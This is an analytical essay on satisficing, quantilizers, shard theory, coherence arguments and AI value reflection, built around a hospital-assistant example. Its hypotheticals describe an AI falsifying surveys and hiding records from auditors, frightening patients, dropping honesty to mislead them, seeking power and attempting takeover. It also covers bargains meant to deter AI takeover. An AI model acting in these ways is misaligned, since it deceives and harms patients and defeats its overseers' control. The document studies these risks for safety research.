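| Fill in the survey itself | 99.9% |

A *threshold satisficer* accepts any plan that is likely enough to work. If it requires a 90% chance of success, all four plans pass. It might take the first one it thinks of, which could well be hiring nurses. If it picks at random among the plans that pass, it will harm or deceive people half the time.

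A *maximizer of a capped utility* gives a future the value 1 if every answer is at least 7, and 0 otherwise. It may look like a satisficer because it gains nothing from raising answers to 8. But it maximizes its chance of reaching the cap, so it fills in the survey itself. The cap doesn't limit how much effort it puts into making sure, so afterwards it still has reason to raise that chance from 99.9% to 99.99%, perhaps by hiding the records from auditors and checking them repeatedly.

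AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximizer. It starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as the plans that human hospital managers would propose, each with the probability that they would propose it. It ranks these plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. If P(a) is the ordinary probability of an action a, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most P(a)/q. Multiplying by any cost that can't be negative, and adding up over all actions, gives

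expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behavior.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of an ordinary plan. This bound holds even for harms that nobody has thought to measure. Suppose one in 1,000 managers' plans discourages complaints, one in 100,000 falsifies the survey, and these plans score higher than all the others. The quantilizer would then discourage complaints 10% of the time and falsify the survey 0.1% of the time. It protects well against bad plans that people almost never propose, but much less against those they propose fairly often.

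The protection also weakens if the agent quantilizes one step at a time. Over three steps, some sequences could become 100³, or a million, times more likely than in ordinary behavior. A larger q is safer but gives up more of the benefit of searching. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for errors with thick tails, q would need to be about 0.5 even when the measure has a 0.9 correlation with the goal.

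A *shard agent* may not represent the hospital's goal. The care rules imagined for the assistant don't include a score of 7. One rule makes the assistant look for a change to its plan when the plan would leave someone less content. This rule doesn't activate for a patient who has reported 4 for years if the plan leaves him at 4, but it does for a patient at 9 if the plan would bring her down to 8. The assistant could therefore miss the hospital's goal for some patients and exceed it for others.

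Some shards resemble satisficers. One rule in Turner's candy shard makes getting candy a subgoal only when the person is hungry and low on sugar, so the rule switches off once eating candy has raised their sugar level. The assistant satisficed on one value when it planned to close a hospital ward, because it needed only to bring patients' reports back to their old level and chose among the remedies by cost. But the stopping point depends on the particular rule, and some rules may not have one. If training gave the assistant more reward the happier its users said they were, it could easily strengthen a habit of looking for further improvements no matter how content they already were.

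### What Turner's planning code does

Turner's rough code for a diamond-valuing agent, which considers five changes to its plan at a time and accepts one that its diamond shard scores higher, provides a more explicit test. His comments describe a loop that continues until the agent can't find a way to make the plan better. (The code itself contains a slip. It scores the old plan where it should score the changed one, so it would never accept any change, but the comments make the intention clear.)

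This procedure has no aspiration level. A new plan has to beat the current one, so the score to beat rises with every improvement. This is *local optimization*, which improves a plan step by step from wherever it starts and stops when none of the nearby changes it tries is better.

Suppose a care shard replaces the diamond shard and scores plans by patients' predicted average report. One plan gives an average of 9.5, and half of all possible changes would raise it. The chance that five random changes all fail to help is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so the agent will almost certainly continue. Another plan gives an average of 4, and one change in 20 would help. The chance that five random changes all fail is now 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the agent will probably stop. A satisficer with a level of 7 would instead accept the first plan and keep trying to improve on the second.

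How much the agent improves its plan depends on how many changes it considers. If one change in 100 is an improvement, a batch of five contains no improvements about 95% of the time, while a batch of 1,000 contains none about 0.004% of the time. In Turner's comments, the agent can also carry out a plan to run a different kind of search, so a small local search could start a much wider one.

A developer could cap the shard's score, so that reports above 7 add nothing. If the world model predicts a single outcome for each plan, the agent would have no reason to improve a plan it expects to bring everyone to 7. If the world model gives probabilities, raising the chance of success from 98% to 99% would still improve the score, and the agent would become a local version of the capped maximizer.

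Turner says the code leaves a lot out, and it isn't evidence of how trained agents plan. But it does show that an agent can avoid searching every possible plan without having a threshold for what counts as good enough.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Even an agent with a threshold may not be safe. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made the best-known argument for this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer accepts any plan under which the *expected* number of paperclips is at least 9. For example, it meets this threshold once it is 90% sure that it has built ten.

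Readers quickly found odd cases. A plan with one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips will almost certainly produce nothing, but the satisficer would accept it because its expected output is ten. An agent that maximized paperclips up to a cap of 9 would prefer a certain nine. Another reader compared a 90% chance of an astronomical number of paperclips with a certainty of 20, and expected the satisficer to prefer the certainty. Armstrong answered that it would be indifferent because both plans meet its threshold, and that it would need another rule to choose between them.

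The tie-breaker therefore matters a great deal. An agent that picks the fastest passing plan maximizes speed. One that picks the cheapest would frighten the hospital's patients, since that costs less than nursing them. Armstrong also considered requiring the agent never to let its expected number of paperclips later fall below the threshold. The agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off once it reached the threshold, because no new information could then lower its expectation.

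His main argument concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. Let U be what the satisficer counts, such as paperclips. An agent that maximizes U generally leads to at least as much expected U as an otherwise equal agent that only satisfices it. A satisficer that has found a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold could therefore turn itself into a maximizer instead and leave the strategy to its new self. If rewriting itself is easy, this may be the simpler way to reach the threshold.

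One reader gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he offers her 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so she would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it. She therefore turns herself into a maximizer before the toss.

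If Sally chose a whole strategy in advance and stuck to it, she could plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. She would act as a maximizer would in this case, but she could still use her old tie-breaker when several strategies are good enough.

Other readers asked why a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold would become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that becoming one would also meet the threshold. His title suggests that a satisficer has a reason to become a maximizer, but outside special cases like Sally's, he shows only that it has no reason *not* to. His inequality also has an exception for worlds in which others punish maximizers. A reader similarly suggested that a satisficer might make modest requests because trying to take over the world would provoke resistance. Still, a satisficer's indifference gives little protection if becoming a maximizer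 could lead to catastrophe.

The argument applies less well to shard agents, because it assumes that the agent has a U to pass on to its new self, and a bundle of care rules doesn't supply one. But an agent can create a maximizer without becoming one. A reader pointed out that a satisficer might build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can, and that the helper might keep going after its maker was satisfied. The assistant could do this by accident if it asked a scheduling program to get the survey scores as high as possible. It would have to give the program an explicit target, and the hospital would then have a program that maximizes reported contentment.

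One reader suggested that satisficing many things at once would be safer. The more goods an agent must secure enough of, the harder it is to do so while ruining some other good that tends to accompany them. Armstrong thought several thresholds could be reduced to one. If the agent wants at least N₁ of one thing and N₂ of another, it can satisfice the smaller of the two surpluses, U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂. But this makes the requirement stricter. Suppose both thresholds are 4, and a coin toss decides which good the agent gets 10 of, leaving it none of the other. It expects 5 of each, so it meets both original thresholds, but it fails the combined one because one of the goods is always 4 short. The reduction also doesn't address the reader's point, since many thresholds can protect a good that none of them covers, whether or not the agent combines them.

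### Satisficing and the tendency to seek power

Another danger comes from the options available to the agent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that many ways of making decisions, including maximizing, minimizing, satisficing and quantilizing, tend to favor actions that keep more outcomes achievable. Turner also developed shard theory.

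One of their examples is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he survives and can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. The maximizer takes the most valuable ending, while the satisficer picks at random among endings worth at least 3.

| Value of death, cherry, apple | Chance that the maximizer survives | Chance that the satisficer survives |
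|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1 |

The maximizer survives under four of the six orders and dies under two. The satisficer is more likely to survive than die under two orders, and equally likely to do either under the other four. Averaged over the six orders, both agents survive two-thirds of the time. An agent that picked an ending at random would survive just as often, because two of the three endings require Pac-Man to be alive. The tendency to survive comes from there being more endings that require survival than death, so satisficing doesn't remove it.

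The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, then at least n times as many rearrangements of the agent's utilities favor the larger set as favor the smaller. This holds for any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli interpret it as a tendency to seek power, because an agent that stays in operation and controls resources can usually reach more outcomes than one that doesn't.

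The theorem counts possible goals but doesn't measure how likely training is to produce each one. Developers don't choose a goal by shuffling utilities among outcomes, and some goals, such as shutting down when told to, favor the smaller set of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the agent can bring about the outcome it selects. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this by contrasting a driver who turns the wheel at random with one who drives to a randomly chosen destination and so needs to know how to drive. Their quantilizer samples evenly from all available outcomes, whereas one that samples from what hospital managers would do inherits the managers' restraint.

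A shard agent needn't choose by expected utility, so this version of the theorem may not cover it. But Turner and Tadepalli give a broader condition, *retargetability*, which can apply to a training process as well as to a decision rule. Roughly, a process is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward, can redirect the resulting agent from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. They compare two learning algorithms on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the reward. Go-Explore, a later one, explores well enough that different rewards would probably lead it to many different parts of the level.

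"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" speculates that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. A method seems retargetable if it can produce an assistant to run either a hospital or an energy grid, depending on what the developers reward. The agents it produces could tend to gain power even if they are made of shards and maximize nothing. Whether a particular assistant would do so depends on which goals its training gave it.

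### Whether language models recognize enough

Experiments with language models give some evidence about whether trained systems respect a limit they are given. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, play simple text games of 100 steps, ten times each. In one game, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. At each step it chose how much to add, and random changes pushed the quantity up or down. Both models mostly succeeded.

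They did much worse with two such quantities, even though neither affected the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both well for the first few steps, then began adding too much to the second. By step 99, that quantity was about 11,000 when it was supposed to stay near 100, and the model was adding 325 units at a time.

In another game, the models divided ten units between two stocks at each step, and each stock brought smaller gains as it grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started sensibly but put all ten units into the first stock from step 11 on. Its last ten units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned about 6.3 in the other stock. A hint about the need for balance improved the models' performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

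Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models drift towards maximizing a single objective. The runs show neither satisficing nor successful maximizing. In the GPT-4o mini run, adding 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for being so far above the target was about 110,000. The model's last large additions were 310, 315, 320 and 325, so it may have been continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this among their possible explanations, along with a learned habit of maximizing and a gradual change in the model's internal state. They publish selected runs but no overall failure rates, and both models are far less capable than those of late 2026.

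Newer models still have trouble knowing when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and abstain from the other. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% of the time when they should abstain. No model got both tasks right in more than 60% of the pairs. Every model except Claude Opus 4.7 did worse at abstaining than at acting.

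An agent may also keep working even when it recognizes that more work is pointless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied mostly small models that answer questions by looking things up. When their source kept failing, models that knew how many actions they had left tended to use them all. Doubling the limit from 8 actions to 16 delayed their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their useless queries, with no gain in success. Telling one model, Qwen3-8B, that it could answer without evidence made it stop earlier, but often too early. On 55% of the questions whose source recovered after three failures, it answered before it saw any real result. Every model did better when a fixed rule made it stop than when it decided for itself.

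These two studies test models' judgment about when to act or stop, but neither tests whether a model wants ever more of something. They suggest that telling an assistant "7 out of 10 is enough" won't by itself make it stop at 7. A model has to keep track of the limit, notice that it has reached it, and act on that, and training can produce one of these abilities without the others.

### Satisfying an AI on purpose

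A 2026 proposal recommends that developers satisfy an AI's existing preferences when doing so costs them little, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. It compares these preferences to hunger. Most people would lie or steal to avoid starving, but hunger does little harm in a society where everyone can get food honestly.

The main example is an AI that wants high reward for each task. Developers would promise it nearly the full reward whenever it appears to cooperate, and perhaps a small bonus for good work. They could find out how much reward is enough by offering it choices between a guaranteed reward and a gamble on a larger one. The AI would then have little to gain from cheating or seizing control of its reward.

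The plan depends on the AI's wants leveling off. Suppose cooperation gives the AI 99% of the most it could want, and it is 95% sure that the developers will keep their promise. Cooperation is then worth about 94% of the maximum. If a failed takeover would leave the AI with nothing, it gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 94%. An AI whose wants never level off might value a successful takeover a thousand times as much as cooperation, so a 0.1% chance of success would be enough. A limit on what an agent wants can therefore make cooperation much more attractive, even if the agent maximizes its chance of getting what it wants.

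The proposal acknowledges several problems. An AI might not believe the promise, or might hide what it wants because it expects its developers to disapprove. When a version of the procedure was tried on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own. A satisfied AI might put less effort into its work. An AI that mostly wanted reward but also had some long-term ambition for power could become more dangerous once it had its reward, because the ambition would then guide more of its behavior. And a vastly more capable AI might be so sure of success that no such bargain would deter it.

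The assistant would be harder to satisfy than an AI whose goal is a high score, because developers can just give out scores. The assistant's care value responds to what people report, and once it runs a national health service, those reports come from a whole country. Developers could easily produce favorable reports on that scale only by rigging the survey or discouraging complaints themselves.

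## Whether reflection would turn care into a goal to be maximized

If training produces an assistant whose care for humans only influences its decisions, reflection could still turn it into a maximizer. Reflection is an agent's examination and revision of its own values and ways of deciding. Once the assistant can examine its habits of thought, it can ask what they are for and pursue that purpose directly.

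### From habits to an explicit goal

Alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis made this argument in reply to Turner's story about value-child. He agrees that shards guide most people most of the time, but he thinks people are most effective when they stop relying on shards.

Ruthenis imagines value-child moving to a tropical island during a pandemic. The boy lives with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. His lessons are recorded videos that he can put off indefinitely, and the ocean is just outside. His shards for working hard developed around classrooms and talkative friends, so they are little use on the island. If he relied on them alone, he would waste a lot of time while reward slowly trained them to handle cake and the sea. Ruthenis thinks the boy can do better by making hard work his explicit goal, because he can then predict what will distract him on the island and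 make a rule against each distraction.

Ruthenis expects an advanced AI to go much further:

1. The agent notices that something keeps pushing its decisions in a certain direction.
2. It studies this push by remembering when it occurred and imagining other cases.
3. It infers what the push is for and records this in its world model as one of its values.
4. It plans for that value everywhere, including in situations where the original shard would never activate.
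5. It treats the values it has inferred as clues to more general ones, and repeats the process until a single goal covers them all.

He gives the example of someone who tenses up at crunching sounds in a forest at night. If she works out that the reaction protects her from ambush, she can avoid camping beside a noisy waterfall and teach her child to do the same. She might then combine "avoid ambushes", "escape from fights you can't win" and "live where there is prey" into "avoid death". Adding her family's happiness and her tribe's resources might give her "human prosperity".

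The assistant could do the same with its care rules. It might infer that they exist to make people report being content, adopt that as a goal, and start to consider the neighbors when it designs a chemical plant. Reflection up to this point would make the neighbors safer, but Ruthenis worries about the last step. A kind person with shards for not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend might combine them into utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much welfare as possible, and then do terrible things in its name. An AI might similarly decide that its wish to keep humans around serves some more abstract purpose that doesn't require humans.

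The third step could also have several outcomes, because the assistant's training is compatible with at least three purposes: high reports of contentment, actual welfare, and high ratings from contractors. An assistant that treats its rules as clues to its purpose might settle on welfare and correct its mistake, which it would have no reason to do if it simply acted on the rules. But it might also settle on ratings, and Ruthenis's argument gives no reason to expect the answer people would want.

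### Whether a planner can outgrow its shards

A defender of shard theory replied that value-child can't adopt a goal without using his shards. According to the theory, learned circuits have to find hard work worth adopting as a goal and keep it in mind when the cake arrives. The defender thinks planning is what happens when shards respond to an imagined situation and their output becomes the next situation to respond to, much as a language model writes a long answer one piece at a time, rather than a separate module that could take over from the shards.

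Ruthenis thinks the planner is separate from the shards. Suppose someone bets that he can sleep in a haunted house, without picturing the inside. His shard against spiders doesn't activate, because he hasn't thought of spiders. If "no spiders" were one of his explicit values, he would check the plan for spiders before accepting the bet. The defender agreed that people can learn to make such checks. But learning that the house has spiders will change his plan only if he is averse to spiders, and that aversion is the old shard.

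People can plan around feelings they don't have now. For example, someone who feels sick can still order a cake for next week, perhaps because she likes to think of herself as sensible. Ruthenis sees this as an early form of a system that plans using a model of the person's shards, and he expects that system to do more of the planning as an agent matures. The defender explains the same behavior with additional shards alone.

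The defender also extended Turner's complaint about a type error, arguing that a summary of a shard should still be a pressure on the next thought or action, and so should be no easier to maximize than the shard itself. Ruthenis answered that the world model can contain a quantity, such as how hard value-child is working. The planner might conclude that this quantity should be as high as possible, which would make value-child a maximizer, or that it should be above a certain number, which would make him a satisficer. The defender didn't see why value-child would draw either conclusion from noticing that he feels an urge to keep quiet at school.

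Ruthenis's answer works for the assistant, whose care value already concerns something it can count. But the defender is right that the assistant needs an extra step to get from "I tend to fix plans that make people less content" to "total reported contentment should be as high as possible". The care rules don't include a total, so the assistant would have to get that idea from somewhere else.

They also disagreed about how often people take this step. The defender thinks that few children who value kindness and friendship give those values up for an ideology as adults, and that many who call themselves utilitarians wear the theory as "attire" and go on making decisions as before. Ruthenis pointed to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can and make a point of acting on abstract conclusions. He expects a superintelligence to take its conclusions at least as seriously. Neither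 offered any figures. Human behavior may be weak evidence about AI, because an AI might be able to edit itself, while a person who adopts a philosophy can't delete her loyalty to her friends.

An AI would still need a reason to turn its care into a goal to be maximized. The defender said that someone who values time with his family wouldn't spend years ranking every possible world by how good it is for family life. An AI that wants successors with its own values could copy itself. Ruthenis replied that a superintelligence should find it trivial to write down its own values, and would do so if the result were more effective.

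### Dogs and diamonds

A critic asked Turner whether a shard-based agent would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer. Turner agreed that a wide range of them would, but he considered this a fairly mild claim. He thinks of a utility function as a "yardstick" that an agent makes for its own use, not as something the agent exists to maximize.

Turner's example is an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, each through its own shard. Suppose it has eight hours a day for making diamonds, at one an hour, and four hours for looking after dogs. It loses two hours of work because the dog shard makes it daydream about dogs, and an hour with the dogs because it worries about diamonds. It ends the day with six diamonds and three hours of dog care. If it changed its habits, it could have eight diamonds and four hours, which would be a gain for both shards. Its current policy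 is *dominated*, because another available policy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

The agent can stop daydreaming without having a utility function, but other kinds of waste are harder to avoid without one. Suppose that when it can see a dog, it will give up three diamonds for an extra hour of dog care, but at work it will give up an hour of dog care for one diamond. If it makes both trades, it has as much time with the dogs as before and two fewer diamonds. To rule out such losses, it needs roughly the same exchange rate in both situations, which a utility function would provide.

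But many utility functions would do this. Suppose the agent looks after d dogs and has g diamonds, starting with ten of each. One function is linear, U = d + g, so each extra dog or diamond is worth as much as the last. Another is concave, V = −1/d − 1/g, so each extra one is worth less than the one before.

| Offer to an agent with 10 dogs and 10 diamonds | Linear (now 20) | Concave (now −0.200) |
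|---|---|---|
| Give up 1 diamond for 2 more dogs | Accept (21) | Accept (−0.194) |
| Give up 2 diamonds for 1 more dog | Refuse (19) | Refuse (−0.216) |
| Keep only 1 dog and have a million diamonds | Accept (1,000,001) | Refuse (−1.000) |
| Take a 50% chance of 1,000 of each, otherwise 1 of each | Accept (1,001) | Refuse (−1.001) |

Both functions prevent the wasteful trades and agree about everyday offers unless the terms are nearly even, but they lead to very different behavior at the extremes. Under the concave function, no number of diamonds makes up for having five dogs or fewer. Suppose an attempt to seize power would bring the agent a million dogs and a million diamonds if it succeeded and leave it with one of each if it failed. The linear agent would try if its chance of success were above about one in 111,000, while the concave agent would need a chance of about 90%.

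Turner expects the shards to choose between such functions by their consequences. For example, they would reject one that would foreseeably fill half the universe with tiny dog-like squiggles and the other half with diamond-like ones, because a shard that formed around caring for dogs wouldn't favor squiggles. He adds that the agent wouldn't spend much computing power on strange situations it doesn't expect to meet. That is sensible, but the linear and concave functions are hardest to tell apart in everyday situations. An agent that checked only those situations could adopt the linear function without noticing what it implies, and later become powerful enough for the difference to matter.

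The critic asked why the agent wouldn't end up with an explicit utility function that represents both values. This would guarantee that the shards never got in each other's way again, and would make it easier for the agent to merge with similar agents. The critic also raised three problems with Turner's reassurance:

- The shards might choose a bad utility function by mistake, since a single shard needn't be very smart.
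- The function might suit the AI but not people.
- Competition might force AIs to become more like maximizers before they are ready, or to build more dangerous successors, just as people find it hard to stop their own AI race.

The second problem is the most serious for the assistant. It would use its current shards to evaluate a proposed utility function, and its care value would not weigh against a future in which frightened patients all report 10 out of 10. A shard for honesty or for respecting people's choices might. But if none did, the assistant could apply Turner's yardstick carefully and still build its mistake into its utility function.

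### Do rational agents have to maximize?

The trades between dogs and diamonds are a simple example of what AI safety researchers call a coherence argument. Philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a person will pay to trade around this cycle repeatedly until he is ruined. Many writers on AI have concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent will avoid such losses and must therefore act as an expected-utility maximizer.

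In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems they cite supports this conclusion. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't show that violating the axioms will make an agent lose anything. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes two of the axioms.

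One of these is *completeness*, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In Thornley's counterexample, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls her attitude a *preferential gap*. A shard-based AI could easily have gaps like this, because shards for honesty and for care needn't share a scale.

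A gap seems to expose the agent to losses. She could trade the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. To prevent this, Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. He proves that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C) and she can foresee the trades and her own choices. Sami Petersen treats the problem more formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and gives a rule for choosing among whole plans that protects agents with incomplete preferences from foreseeable losses.

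A critic in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems are real and that completeness is a reasonable assumption, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter pointed out that an agent following Thornley's policy will look from the outside as if it had assigned values to its options all along. Each choice restricts the later ones, so after enough choices few gaps in the agent's preferences may be left.

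Some successful organizations tolerate incoherent preferences. Suppose a company board has three members and decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies let their boards vote this way despite strong competition. A cycle does harm only if someone notices it and can exploit it, and removing it takes effort that the company could spend on something else.

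### When shards make a deal

An agent might still complete its preferences because its parts gain from a deal. Wentworth and a co-author make this case in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which reverses a view that Wentworth had defended four years earlier. Two friends, John and David, share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it for another. Either of them can veto a swap. They value three of the toppings as follows:

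| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Each could agree to give up his veto sometimes, with probabilities that keep their chance of getting anchovy the same. They would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If the deal moves ten percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, each gains 0.1 on average. Wentworth and his co-author argue that such deals remain worthwhile until the pair acts as a single utility maximizer.

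This is the closest formal model of shards merging, though it starts from parts that already have utility functions, which shards don't. It also assumes that both friends have the same beliefs about future offers, and that they think ahead when they make the deal but not when they decide whether to accept a swap.

Thornley used this last feature to argue, in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, that the friends have no reason to make a deal. If they can foresee the offers, they can avoid any sequence of swaps when another would be at least as good for both and better for one. They would then take the anchovy so they could swap it for pepperoni, and would gain nothing from a deal. If they can't foresee the offers, they won't know what they are missing, so they have no reason to change. Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing exactly which offers will come, as most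 real agents must. Wentworth's reply is good because a deal made under uncertainty can still improve everyone's prospects.

Thornley also acknowledged that an agent may not care whether it keeps its gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to keep that preference, since losing it could lead to choices it now considers worse. But if it has no preference between X and Y, it loses nothing by its present standards if it later acquires one. This is a problem for Thornley, who hopes to use gaps to build AIs that don't resist being shut down.

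Training might close some gaps before the agent reflects. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data used to align AI generally come from people who had to prefer one option to another and couldn't call the two incomparable. For instance, a contractor might have to choose between a comforting reply and a frank one. If the assistant learns from thousands of such choices, it may acquire an exchange rate between comfort and honesty that none of the contractors had.

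Coherence arguments therefore give shard agents some reason to become more consistent, but they don't show that every capable agent must maximize expected utility. An agent that does maximize it could still have the concave function instead of the linear one.

### Simpler values

Agents might also revise their values because they want simpler ones. In *Value systematization* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Ngo compares this to the way physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest moral example is utilitarianism, which replaces many intuitions with a concern for total welfare.

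An agent that systematizes its values has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving the values it already has. Utilitarians care more about simplicity than most people do, so they accept conclusions that others find repugnant. The urge to systematize also varies by subject, as people often look for principles behind their moral judgments but rarely behind their taste in food.

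Reflection could have good or bad results in an AI. Ngo suggests that an AI that values obedience and human morality might come to care about what people would want under ideal conditions, while one that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to want influence over them. He thinks people who discuss shards overlook how much such a change could undermine earlier values. For example, someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means to welfare, and start lying whenever it is useful.

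This would be dangerous for the hospital patients. The assistant's honesty shard may be all that stops it from misleading them about the consequences of complaining. If the assistant decided that honesty was valuable only because it keeps people content, patients would lose that protection, even though the assistant's care value hadn't changed. The assistant might also be drawn to simplify its values to reported contentment, because that is easier to define and measure than welfare.

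Ngo has doubts about the most extreme version of this story, in which an AI ends up wanting to fill the universe with a tiny, meaningless shape. The AI's earlier values would reject such a goal, and he expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people. Brains are short of space and data, so people may need simplicity more than AIs do. An advanced AI would think in terms of both large and small things, so "human flourishing" might be almost as simple for it as a molecular shape. He adds that values can also become narrower. An AI that wants resources may end up wanting just money if it trains only on tasks where money is the sole resource. He calls the whole account speculative.

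Ruthenis had once held a very similar view, but he had changed his mind about the cause by the time he commented on *Value systematization*. He asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about some W that summarizes them. It could instead use W as a shortcut and check the results against X, Y and Z. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob might try to improve the world economy because it helps them both, without coming to love the economy. People sometimes forget what the shortcut was for, but Ruthenis thinks an ideal agent wouldn't.

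Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to check against. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may have no procedure for cases where they conflict, and may not know exactly what counts as a lie. Systematizing answers these questions but changes the values. Other commenters thought an agent could follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, or add an exception to one of them, as people often do. The assistant's values could stay quite vague in ordinary conversations, but a government that put it in charge of a health service would probably want it to have a consistent policy.

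Ruthenis also described how an agent might delete a value that its other values always outvote, since that value uses computing power without affecting any decision. For example, an assistant that spent years designing chemical plants might find that its care value had never changed a design. Deleting it would make no difference until the assistant returned to the hospital.

In his critique of Turner's diamond plan, Soares argued that the result of reflection depends heavily on how an agent resolves its internal conflicts. Someone who could never kill a hundred thousand people one after another might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, she might become consistent by deciding to care about distant people as much as she cares about those in front of her, or by deciding that the people in front of her deserve no more concern than distant people get.

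Soares adds that the most strongly felt value doesn't always prevail on reflection. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking his opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it may end up endorsing the unease. So measuring how strongly each of the assistant's shards affects its behavior today may not show which ones it would keep after reflection. An assistant that protects its users but forgets the neighbors of its chemical plants could become consistent by protecting everyone, or by protecting no one unless its task requires it. The same uncertainty applies to how a powerful AI would come to regard beings much weaker than itself.

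### Agents without final goals

All of this assumes that an agent reflecting on its values looks for a goal behind them. Two proposals from 2026 reject that assumption and take virtues as their model.

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues that rational people don't direct their actions at final goals. A mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics, which tends to lead to more excellent mathematics by her and others, but she doesn't usually seek power to maximize the amount of good mathematics in the universe. The essay sums up this way of acting as "promote x x-ingly." For example, a kind person promotes kindness by kind means.

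According to the essay, such an agent also reflects differently. A typical utilitarian who notices that honesty promotes welfare will suspect that honesty matters only as a means. The essay's agent takes the same fact as evidence that honesty and welfare belong together and are both worth caring about, so it would have no reason to downgrade honesty the way Ngo's utilitarian does.

The essay proposes a decision rule with two parts. An action gets points for its own kindness, up to some limit, and for the kindness it is likely to lead to in the agent's later actions, up to a lower limit. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3, and the assistant has to close a hospital ward:

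| Plan | Kindness now | Later kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nurses to patients' homes | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Send fewer nurses and use the time to improve its future care | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Frighten patients now to win control of the health service and run it kindly for decades | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The assistant would give up a little kindness now for a large gain later, but it would not accept the cruelty of the third plan for any future gain. An agent that maximized total kindness over time might choose that plan. The essay accepts that one can still describe the assistant as maximizing a utility function, though an unnatural-looking one. The assistant's rule limits how much it will sacrifice for the future, much as the concave function limited what the dog lover would risk.

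The rule works only if kind methods spread kindness nearly as well as ruthless ones, at least in ordinary circumstances. The essay argues that they often do. If a government promotes democracy through a secret police, for example, the police may gradually take over. The essay also acknowledges that it can be hard to say where a practice ends. An AI mathematician might count taking over the planet's computers as part of doing mathematics, and an AI marriage therapist on Mars might strip the Earth for resources to serve one couple better. To address this, the essay proposes adding general virtues, such as honesty and respect, that apply to everything the AI does.

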